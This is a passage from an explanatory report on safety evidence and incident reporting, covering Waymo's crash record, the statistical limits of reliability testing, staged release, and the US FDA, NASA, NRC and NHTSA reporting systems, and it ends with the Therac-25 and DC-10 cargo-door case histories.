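Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's simplest calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were adding about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

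The result for injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. These numbers are smaller, but chance still doesn't explain the difference, because three crashes would be unlikely if the true average were more than eight.

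Most of the remaining doubt concerns the comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo built its benchmark from police reports and applied a 32% correction because people don't report every injury. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Waymo's cars also drive nearly half their California miles empty, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and an empty car has no passengers to injure. But empty miles would not explain why Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

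There is also some independent support. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than for human drivers, although in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher.

Waymo's record does not yet answer the question about deaths. It was slightly short of 275 million miles in June, and it includes at least one fatal crash. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's cars in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but RAND's benchmark counts the death either way. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, which Waymo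 could reach in spring 2027 if there have been no other deaths and none follow. At its present pace, Waymo would need 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its motorway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites. Deaths per mile differ between city streets and motorways, so a clean record on one would be only weak evidence of safety on the other.

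A fleet can also have a good average safety record while many hazards remain undiscovered. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that roads produce huge numbers of situations that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. The fleet would then meet a dangerous situation about every 100,000 miles. After 271 million miles, it would have met only about 2,400 kinds, so even if engineers fixed each one after its first appearance, about 7,600 would remain.

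Koopman also points out that the system includes the people who help the cars remotely. If a power cut disrupts hundreds of cars, they may all need help at once, and a record of isolated requests for help shows little about that situation. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey considers current crash data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

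### Faster tests

The calculations for flight computers assume that a test takes as long as real use. For a system that rarely has to act, engineers can run the tests much faster. Butler and Finelli calculate the waiting time if each test takes a tenth of a second and the required failure rate stays the same:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
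| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warn that slow systems usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second is optimistic. Someone also has to check each answer, which may take longer than producing it.

Emergency systems suit this approach best. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the software based on its development and analysis, and extensive testing later supported the 1-in-1,000 figure. Supporting that figure with 99% confidence takes about 4,600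 tests without a failure, which engineers could finish in just over three days at one test a minute.

Engineers can rerun all the accelerated tests when the software changes, but this kind of testing is poor at accounting for changed conditions. If 1% of real demands are of a kind that the simulator never produces, the system could fail on all of them and still pass every test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are right. If the checker detects only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

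### Justified beliefs

Engineers can also strengthen a short test with other evidence, such as a proof or a thorough inspection, but it is hard to express that evidence as a number without exaggerating it. Bishop and colleagues suggest asking an expert for only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that this system fails at most once in 100,000 demands", and then making the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

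In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the system's failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 demands and a 1% chance that it fails on every demand. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1 in 100, a thousand times worse than the expert's figure. To claim 1 in 1,000 on this basis, the expert would need to be about 99.9% confident in that figure of 1 in 100,000.

Combining this belief with testing gives a much stronger result. A system that always fails can't pass even one test. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst assumption about the remaining 1% is that the system fails about once in 1,000 demands, because it would still have had a 37% chance of passing them all. Even then, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 70,000. The rule of three alone would give an upper bound of only 3 in 1,000 from the same tests.

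This is a large gain, but nearly all of it comes from the expert's 99%, a figure experts rarely have the data to justify. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. If programmers change the software, the expert has to judge whether the old evidence still applies, and a proof may need redoing. If the conditions change, even a correct proof may rest on a false assumption, as with the Airbus whose wheels did not turn on a wet runway.

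### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers often want to reuse software that has a long record in other products. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs showing about 100 million hours of operation without a relevant failure. By the rule of three, that would support a failure rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is better than the customer needs.

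Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument because the calculation holds only if inputs in the new product have exactly the same distribution as in the old ones. They say a similar distribution is not enough. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If the old users never entered that combination and the new product occasionally produces it, the software will fail despite its record. The logs must also contain every failure, but an office worker who restarts a frozen computer may never report the freeze.

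Even the developers may not know which conditions matter. In one assessment, the developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Daniels and Tudor think statistics from failure-free operation are usually misleading, even when the conditions look the same. A program that can't handle 29 February could run from 1 March 2016 through 28 February 2020, a total of 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. They also object to adding up hours from many copies of a program. If hospitals ran a million infusion pumps for 40 days each, they would accumulate 960 million hours without seeing a failure caused by the pumps' clocks returning to zero on the fiftieth day.

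These examples are persuasive, but testers can address some of them by counting the right kind of exposure. For the clock, they can count the pumps that have run for more than 50 days, and for the calendar, the leap days the program has run through. It is harder to think of the clock or the calendar in the first place. Daniels and Tudor also point out that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developer can justify carrying the old hours over. A product updated every month may never build up a long enough record to support a strong claim.

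Some critics of probability prefer strict development standards and formal proof. They cite aviation, writing that in nearly 30 years of passenger service no airliner has been lost because software developed to the industry's standard failed to meet its requirements. The record is impressive, but citing it is also an argument from past use. It also excludes accidents involving wrong requirements, which contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Littlewood and Strigini reply that even a dispute about which development methods are safest is a dispute about how often accidents will follow.

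### Staged release

If developers can't collect enough evidence before release, they can release the product to a few users first and add more only while it remains safe. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars, with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argued that each period of safe use can support confidence that the next will be safe.

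For an observer with no prior belief, one clean stage gives only a 50% chance that another of the same length will be clean. Engineers may instead have good reason to be 90% sure that the software contains no dangerous fault. For the remaining 10% chance that it does, they assume the worst-case failure rate, which is low enough that the software could have passed the first stage but high enough to cause an accident in the next.

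| Belief that there is no dangerous fault | Chance that an equal stage will be clean | Chance that a stage ten times as long will be clean |
|---|---|---|
| No prior belief | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | At least 97% | At least 93% |

If we are initially 50% confident that a system will never fail, then after one clean stage, the chance that a second stage of the same length will also be clean is at least 83%. Staged release can therefore justify the next modest expansion long before anyone could demonstrate a very low failure rate. But it exposes some people to a risk that nobody has measured yet, so the first stages should be small and the possible harm limited.

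The calculation assumes that the same software meets the same conditions at every stage, and a growing company usually changes both. Suppose Waymo installed entirely new software every quarter. Each version would drive only 50 million miles, and a quarter without a death would show only that the fatality rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, which is over five times the human rate. Changes in the injury rate would be easier to detect. At present rates, the cars would have about 34 injury crashes in a quarter and human drivers about 190 over the same distance, so one quarter would be enough to reveal a large improvement or a serious deterioration.

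Driving conditions differ between cities. *Data* gives a human benchmark of 1.98 injury crashes per million miles for Phoenix, about half the figure for Waymo's five areas combined. Waymo's advantage over the human benchmark is about 70% in Phoenix, compared with 82% across all five areas. A company that has driven safely in Phoenix should therefore start with a small fleet in the next city instead of counting all its Phoenix miles as evidence that it will be safe there.

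Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar policy for software changes, in which engineers make small improvements and leave each one in use long enough to build a convincing record. They thought it could work only if the parts of the system interact in simple, well-understood ways, so that a change to one part can't disrupt the others. A company following this policy could keep its software fixed while it adds cars in one city, and keep the number of cars steady when it installs a new version. An accident after either step would be easier to trace to the change.

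## How incident reports are collected and turned into findings

Suppose the fictional infusion pump goes on sale with one remaining defect. After a pause, it speeds up to deliver the missed dose, even if a nurse has already injected that dose by hand. On a surgical ward, a patient receives twice the intended amount and stops breathing, and a nurse revives him. The same overdose will eventually happen in other hospitals unless the engineers who designed the pump hear about this one.

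Gailmard, Spence and colleagues want a reporting system for AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, they list the decisions behind any such system: which events people report, what the reports must say, who files them and how soon, who sees them, and what penalties or protections apply. Four American agencies have made these decisions differently, largely because each was reacting to a different accident.

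### Medical devices

The nurse first has to suspect the pump. Its display shows no fault, so she may well conclude that a colleague injected too much. If she suspects the pump, she tells the hospital's risk manager, who sets it aside with its record of doses.

The hospital's legal duties depend on how badly the patient was hurt. According to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide, a hospital has 10 working days to report a death to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer. It has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the manufacturer may never hear of it. The manufacturer must report all three kinds of event it learns of to the FDA, normally within 30 days, or within five if the matter is urgent.

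The manufacturer's engineers then look for the cause. The pump's record shows only that the motor ran as the software ordered, so the engineers also need the patient's chart, which records the injection. Their report to the FDA includes a code for the device's problem, a code for the harm to the patient, and a written description. FDA staff can then search for similar reports from other hospitals.

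In the early 1970s a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, injured thousands of women, and in 1976 Congress gave the FDA much wider powers over medical devices. The agency began requiring manufacturers to report device problems in 1984. Two years later, congressional auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and in 1990 Congress required hospitals to report them too.

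The FDA now receives over two million reports a year. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* list 2,888,001 device records for 2025, compared with 53,114 for 2000. An incident can appear more than once in these totals. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's database will hold four records of it.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying in cloud as it approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

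The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 and handed it to NASA in April 1976. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and decide which ones need fuller analysis. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. The staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission. They code the rest for a public database and destroy the original.

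When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it can't order them to fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. A published chart and the controllers' chart showed the loop turning in different directions. This latent defect in a document could have remained until a pilot turned one way while a controller expected the other. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by October.

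Pilots who file reports get limited protection from FAA penalties. The agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violation in the previous five years and sent the report within ten days.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert per 280 reports. According to the same document, monthly intake now generally exceeds 10,000 reports, although the figure for February 2026 was 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent over half of the February reports, and mechanics sent only 260. The system is therefore better suited to finding a confusing chart or procedure than a crack that only a mechanic would see.

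NASA says the reports contributed to several changes in the industry, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical times. But it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the programme has prevented.

### Nuclear plants and precursor analysis

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor escaped damage because it was at low power and the operators realised in time what was wrong. Eighteen months later the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose operators had never been told about Davis-Besse.

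In 1978, a review group urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study precursors, which are events that complete part of a known path to an accident. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident. By law, plant operators must send the NRC a written report of each event that meets its criteria. Engineers at a national laboratory screen these reports and pass on any that involve, for example, a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. An NRC analyst then adjusts the plant's risk model to match what happened and calculates how close the event came to damaging the reactor's core.

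Suppose a plant loses outside power three times a century. It has two emergency generators, each with a 2% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, there is a 10% chance of core damage before somebody restores power. During a test, a technician discovers that one generator has been unable to start for three months.

The chance of losing outside power in any three months is 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.0075. Core damage would also have required the other generator to fail and the operators to restore power too late:

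0.0075 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

Strictly, the analyst subtracts the risk the plant would have run in those months with both generators working, but that is only 3 × 10⁻⁷. The result is how much the broken generator increased the probability of core damage.

The calculation changes if outside power failed during those three months and the second generator started. The power cut then has a probability of 1, so the chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 × 10⁻³. The analyst still includes the probability of the second generator failing, even though it worked, because it might not have. The NRC can therefore treat an event that ended harmlessly as a serious warning.

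A real event at the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996 received the same score. A transformer shorted during a storm and cut off outside power, and a faulty breaker kept one emergency generator disconnected for nearly two and a half hours.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets three thresholds. The counts below combine the agency's figures for 2015 to 2024 with its historical list. Each level includes the ones below it.

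| Level | Probability of core damage | Events, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 10⁻⁶ | 74 |
| Important precursor | At least 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| Significant precursor | At least 10⁻³ | 0 |

The most recent significant precursor was again at Davis-Besse, where inspectors found in 2002 that the reactor vessel's lid had badly degraded. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives that event, together with other faults at the plant, a score of 6 × 10⁻³.

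According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening eliminated 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth, a failed generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for which the operator had filed no event report. Most of the ten involved emergency generators, several of which had been out of order for about three months. Limits on the time between tests are meant to control latent failures of this kind.

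The number of precursors is a rough measure. The NRC analyses each reactor separately, so one failed generator that served two reactors at Susquehanna counted as two precursors. For events that begin with a shutdown or a power cut, the threshold also varies between plants. A transformer fire at Waterford in 2024 scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below that plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it did not count as a precursor. A power cut at South Texas counted even though its score was lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

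Analysts also search for failures that overlapped. If one safety pump was out of order from January through March and another from mid-February to mid-May, the plant had neither for six weeks, even though each report describes a single broken pump. However, analysts look back no more than a year, and operators don't usually have to report the failure of one pump when others can do the same job.

A more basic limitation is that the score comes from a risk model, so the analyst may give a low score to an event that reveals an unmodelled path to an accident, or screen the event out. The NRC had earthquakes in all its plant models only by the end of 2017, and most still leave out fires or floods inside the plant. One purpose of the programme is therefore to correct the models. The operator has 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis before the NRC publishes it and returns the final version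 to the plant.

### Early warning on the roads

In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about 21 cases in which the tread had come off Firestone tyres. The agency took no action. Ford began replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999, and American law did not require it to tell anyone at home. Firestone recalled millions of tyres in August 2000, and NHTSA eventually linked them to 271 deaths in the United States, many in Ford Explorers that rolled over.

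Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn. Large vehicle manufacturers must now send NHTSA data every quarter, including each claim that a defect killed or injured someone. They also submit counts of warranty claims, customer complaints and dealer reports, broken down by model, year and part of the vehicle. They must also report safety campaigns abroad. NHTSA's analysts look for models with unusual numbers and can open an investigation that leads to a recall.

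Warranty claims are useful because they often come before anyone is hurt. If 2% of the owners of one model have had a steering part replaced, compared with 0.1% for similar cars, the agency has a reason to look into the part. But the codes for parts are broad, and a defect can be missed if a mechanic records a stalled engine as an electrical fault.

Owners can also complain to NHTSA directly. In 2015 the transport department's inspector general found that a single employee did the first reading of these complaints, hundreds of them a day, and set about 90% aside. Collecting more complaints would not have helped much while one person was screening them all.

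### Disproportionality: comparing shares of reports

The FDA has too many reports for its staff to study each one as closely as the NRC studies its own. A computer can first pick out devices with an unusual mix of complaints. Suppose 20 of the FDA's 400 reports about the infusion pump mention an overdose after a pause, compared with 100 of its 20,000 reports about all other pumps.

| | Overdose after a pause | All reports | Share |
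|---|---|---|---|
| This pump | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other pumps | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Dividing 5% by 0.5% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10. If the pump were no different from the others, the ratio would be about 1. Drug regulators, who developed the method, have commonly considered a ratio worth investigating if it is at least 2, is based on three or more reports, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

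A ratio of 10 does not mean that this pump is ten times as likely to give an overdose, because the 400 and the 20,000 are counts of reports, not uses. Suppose hospitals had used this pump two million times and all the others combined two million times. There would then be one overdose report per 100,000 uses of this pump and one per 20,000 uses of the others, so this pump's rate would be a fifth of the others'. The ratio would be high only because users reported so few other problems with this pump.

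The ratio also depends on which reports are in the comparison group. Chen (2026), writing for a trade guide, counted 14.4 million device reports from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than half were about glucose monitors and insulin pumps, mainly because a few manufacturers file so many reports. Suppose an analyst added 20,000 glucose monitor reports to the comparison group, none of which mentioned an overdose after a pause. The share of the group's reports that mention one would fall to 0.25%, and the ratio would double to 20, although nothing about the infusion pump had changed.

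News coverage can have a similar effect. If a newspaper article about the pump prompted 40 nurses to report old overdoses, 60 of 440 reports would describe overdoses and the ratio would be 27. An analyst can check for this by comparing the dates of the reports with the dates of the overdoses. Somebody still has to read the 20 reports, examine the pumps and reproduce the fault to find out whether the defect is real.

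### Missing reports and missing exposure

Most incidents never reach a reporting system. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported to their own hospital's system only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, mostly because they did not think the events needed reporting.

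Legal duties alone do not ensure complete or prompt reporting. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury to NHTSA between 2003 and 2014 and paid a $70 million penalty. Even in the closely regulated nuclear field, nobody identified a fiscal 2024 event at a Massachusetts medical imaging company as serious enough for the NRC's annual report to Congress until January 2026, according to NRC staff. The staff were not notified immediately when the event happened.

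Under-reporting would be easier to correct for if its rate were constant. If hospitals always reported 5% of overdoses, analysts could multiply the number of reports by 20 to estimate the total. But if the proportion reported rises from 5% to 10% after a training course, the number of reports doubles even if the number of overdoses stays the same.

Aviation shows how hard report totals are to interpret. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA took the high number of reports in 2023 as a good sign. When reports to a programme for charter airlines fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation also saw encouraging signs, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, but promised to check whether people had tired of reporting. Either explanation could be right, and the totals don't show which. Reports to NASA rose by 62% between 2020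 and 2023, but people flew much less in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the 2023 total was slightly below the 2019 total.

The FDA's growing totals of adverse event reports are just as ambiguous. When they reached a record of 939,233 in 2012, an FDA official quoted in Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Hit All-Time High* suggested that publicity about recalls and the agency's interest in certain problems might be partly responsible. Medtech Insight's *Adverse Events Stack Up At FDA* recounts that the agency offered three possible reasons for another record a few years later. One was trouble with particular devices, which would mean that patients were in more danger, but the other two, better reporting by manufacturers and wider awareness of the rules, could raise the total without any added danger.

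An analyst needs both the number of failures and the exposure to calculate a failure rate. The four systems differ greatly in this respect.

| System | Who reports | Is exposure known? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | No | A selection of anonymous reports |
| FDA | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals by law, others voluntarily | No | Reports without names or trade secrets |
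| NRC | Plant operators by law | Yes, in years of reactor operation | Most event reports and the full precursor analyses |
| NHTSA | Manufacturers by law, owners voluntarily | Partly, from the number of vehicles built | Owners' complaints and claims of death or injury, but not warranty data |

The NRC can therefore say that American reactors had roughly one precursor for every 13 years of operation from 2015 to 2024, with no significant trend. NASA can't make a comparable statement about misread charts. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) says its reports can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. Such reports may be enough to find a latent defect, because a single detailed report can reveal a design flaw, but they usually aren't enough to determine whether a repair has worked.

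### Do near misses predict severe accidents?

Reporting systems collect near misses on the assumption that they have something in common with accidents. The idea owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he wrote that for each accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that they could prevent deaths at the top by reducing the small accidents at the bottom.

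Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's figures, because his original records are lost. Later writers found different ratios in other industries, which is not surprising, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to be fatal than a trip in an office.

The evidence is mixed on whether minor and severe accidents share their causes. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared near misses, minor accidents and serious ones on British railways and found similar proportions for 18 of 21 types of cause. Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from over 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. But Barnett and Wang (2000) found that large American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates. Airline crashes are so rare that chance may have affected that result, and careful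 airlines may also report more of their incidents.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the type of near miss matters more than the number. Suppose a hospital halves the number of kinked tubes on its infusion pumps. Its total of near misses would fall sharply, but the risk of a double dose after a pause would stay the same, so a manager who judged safety by the total would be misled. A nurse who stops the pump halfway through a double dose learns more about that risk, because she has seen almost the whole accident.

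Precursor analysis weights each event by its chance of ending in disaster. Of the 74 precursors the NRC counted from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Counting alone would have given those two less than 3% of the weight. Few other industries have risk models good enough for this calculation, but engineers can still ask how many safeguards were left in each near miss.

### Confidentiality or disclosure

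People are more willing to report their own mistakes if they won't be punished for it. Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in 2000, when they risked punishment. In 2001 a new law gave them confidentiality and protection from penalties, and they filed 980 in the first year. Their mistakes are very unlikely to have increased that much, so most of the rise probably came from greater willingness to report. Protected reports may also be more detailed. The Air Charter Safety Foundation says crews who don't fear enforcement are more willing to describe their own errors, and engineers often need those details to understand why a display misled someone.

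Confidentiality has drawbacks, however. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, an investigator who thinks of a question a year later can't ask the pilot. Outsiders also can't check whether the agency overlooked something.

From 1997 the FDA allowed some manufacturers to send summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and it left these summaries out of its public database. The agency received 939,233 reports in 2012, but the public database has only about 488,000 device records for that year. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed how much was missing. For surgical staplers, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while manufacturers had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the summary programme. A surgeon who checked the database would have been badly misled. The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and published the old files.

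The NRC is the most open, posting many event notifications online within days, before anyone has fully investigated them. Some turn out to be mistaken. NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 18, 2025* (2025), for example, marks a notification from a drug imaging company in Arkansas as retracted. Early publication can embarrass a company needlessly, but it lets other operators check their own equipment straight away.

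Lawsuits give a manufacturer a reason to fix a defect, since it may have to pay damages, and lawyers can force it to hand over documents that no regulator has seen. But the threat of a lawsuit also discourages engineers from writing down their doubts, and lawyers who discover a defect can keep it from regulators. The New York Times reported in 2001 that a group of lawyers had noticed the pattern of Firestone tyre failures in 1996 but had not told NHTSA for four years, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would weaken their cases.

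Much of the disagreement disappears if the rules for individuals differ from the rules for companies. A pilot or nurse who reports a mistake may be the only person who knows about it, so a threat of punishment is likely to prevent the report. A manufacturer already has complaints and warranty claims in its files, and Honda's case suggests that it needs to face a penalty for withholding them. Gailmard and colleagues similarly recommend requiring companies to report a short list of severe events and letting anyone report less severe ones voluntarily. They warn that a broad or vague duty to report would either discourage people from reporting or flood the agency with poor reports.

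A short list of reportable events can miss a new defect. The infusion pump's first double doses might harm nobody, and a hospital required to report only deaths and serious injuries would not have to mention them. The manufacturer would then depend on a nurse who thought the pump had behaved oddly and chose to report it.

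## Four defects revealed by accidents and field reports

Manufacturers learned of severe defects in a radiotherapy machine, an airliner's cargo door, a car's ignition switch and the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, but left the products in use. In each case, people died after the first warning, and investigators later worked out who had known what.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. The beam hit a target, which produced the X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the radiation. The equipment for each kind of treatment sat on a turntable, which the software rotated into position. If the stronger beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

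The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which a single programmer had written. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from lawsuits and government files, but could not get details of how AECL developed the software.

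The first of two defects was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the timing of events. When an operator chose X-rays, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software stopped checking for corrections after the first magnet. If the operator noticed a mistake and changed "X" to "E" within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays.

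The second defect resembled the one in the infusion pump's clock. The software checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter several hundred times while the operator prepared a treatment, and every 256th addition returned the counter to zero. If the operator pressed "set" while the counter was zero, the software skipped the check.

AECL had drawn up a fault tree in March 1983. Its analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, apparently considering only hardware faults, and didn't explain the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told customers that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of use. Even if it never failed in that time, the rule of three would support only the claim that it failed less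 than once every 900 hours on average.

In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical dose of about 200. AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the accident before she sued, although the physicist had asked "some rather odd questions".

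The next overdose came seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL couldn't reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. AECL changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer, while admitting to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that winter, the hospital staff ruled out the machine partly because of this claim. AECL also told them there had apparently been no similar injuries.

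In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, received a huge overdose, but the machine displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The beam had been too strong for the detectors to measure. The operator was used to harmless interruptions (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days), so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit him again. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, found nothing, and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw the same message, and another patient was fatally injured.

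The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and asked the operator to show him what she had typed. After many attempts, they found that the fault appeared only when she corrected the entry quickly, as an experienced operator would. Hager had to practise before he could trigger it himself. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until he told them to type faster.

AECL then wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. While AECL and the FDA were still negotiating a full repair, the counter defect caused an overdose at Yakima in January 1987. In February the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use, and AECL eventually added hardware that could shut off the beam without the software.

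Three of the six patients died from their overdoses or complications. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors had caused the first three accidents. They concluded that fixing individual bugs would not have made the machine safe, because a single software error could still have led to an overdose. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warned that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain.

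### The DC-10's cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. A baggage handler could pull down the locking handle even if the latches had not fully closed. If the door then came off in flight, the cargo hold lost its pressure at once, while the cabin above it did not. The floor between them had inadequate vents, so it collapsed under the pressure difference. The cables that controlled the tail ran through that floor.

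Convair, the subcontractor for the door, had described almost exactly this accident in an FMEA it prepared in 1969, according to *Destination Disaster* (1976), by the journalists Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page. Convair's analysts considered a door that seemed locked but wasn't, and traced the consequences to a broken floor and damaged controls. McDonnell Douglas left this scenario out of the analysis it submitted to the FAA.

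A door then blew off during a ground test in 1970. FAA inspectors knew about it and the agency ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. The designers added a small vent door that was supposed to stay open and keep the aircraft from pressurising unless the cargo door was locked. But the vent door wasn't an independent safeguard, because it was linked to the locking handle and a handler who forced the handle down also closed the vent.

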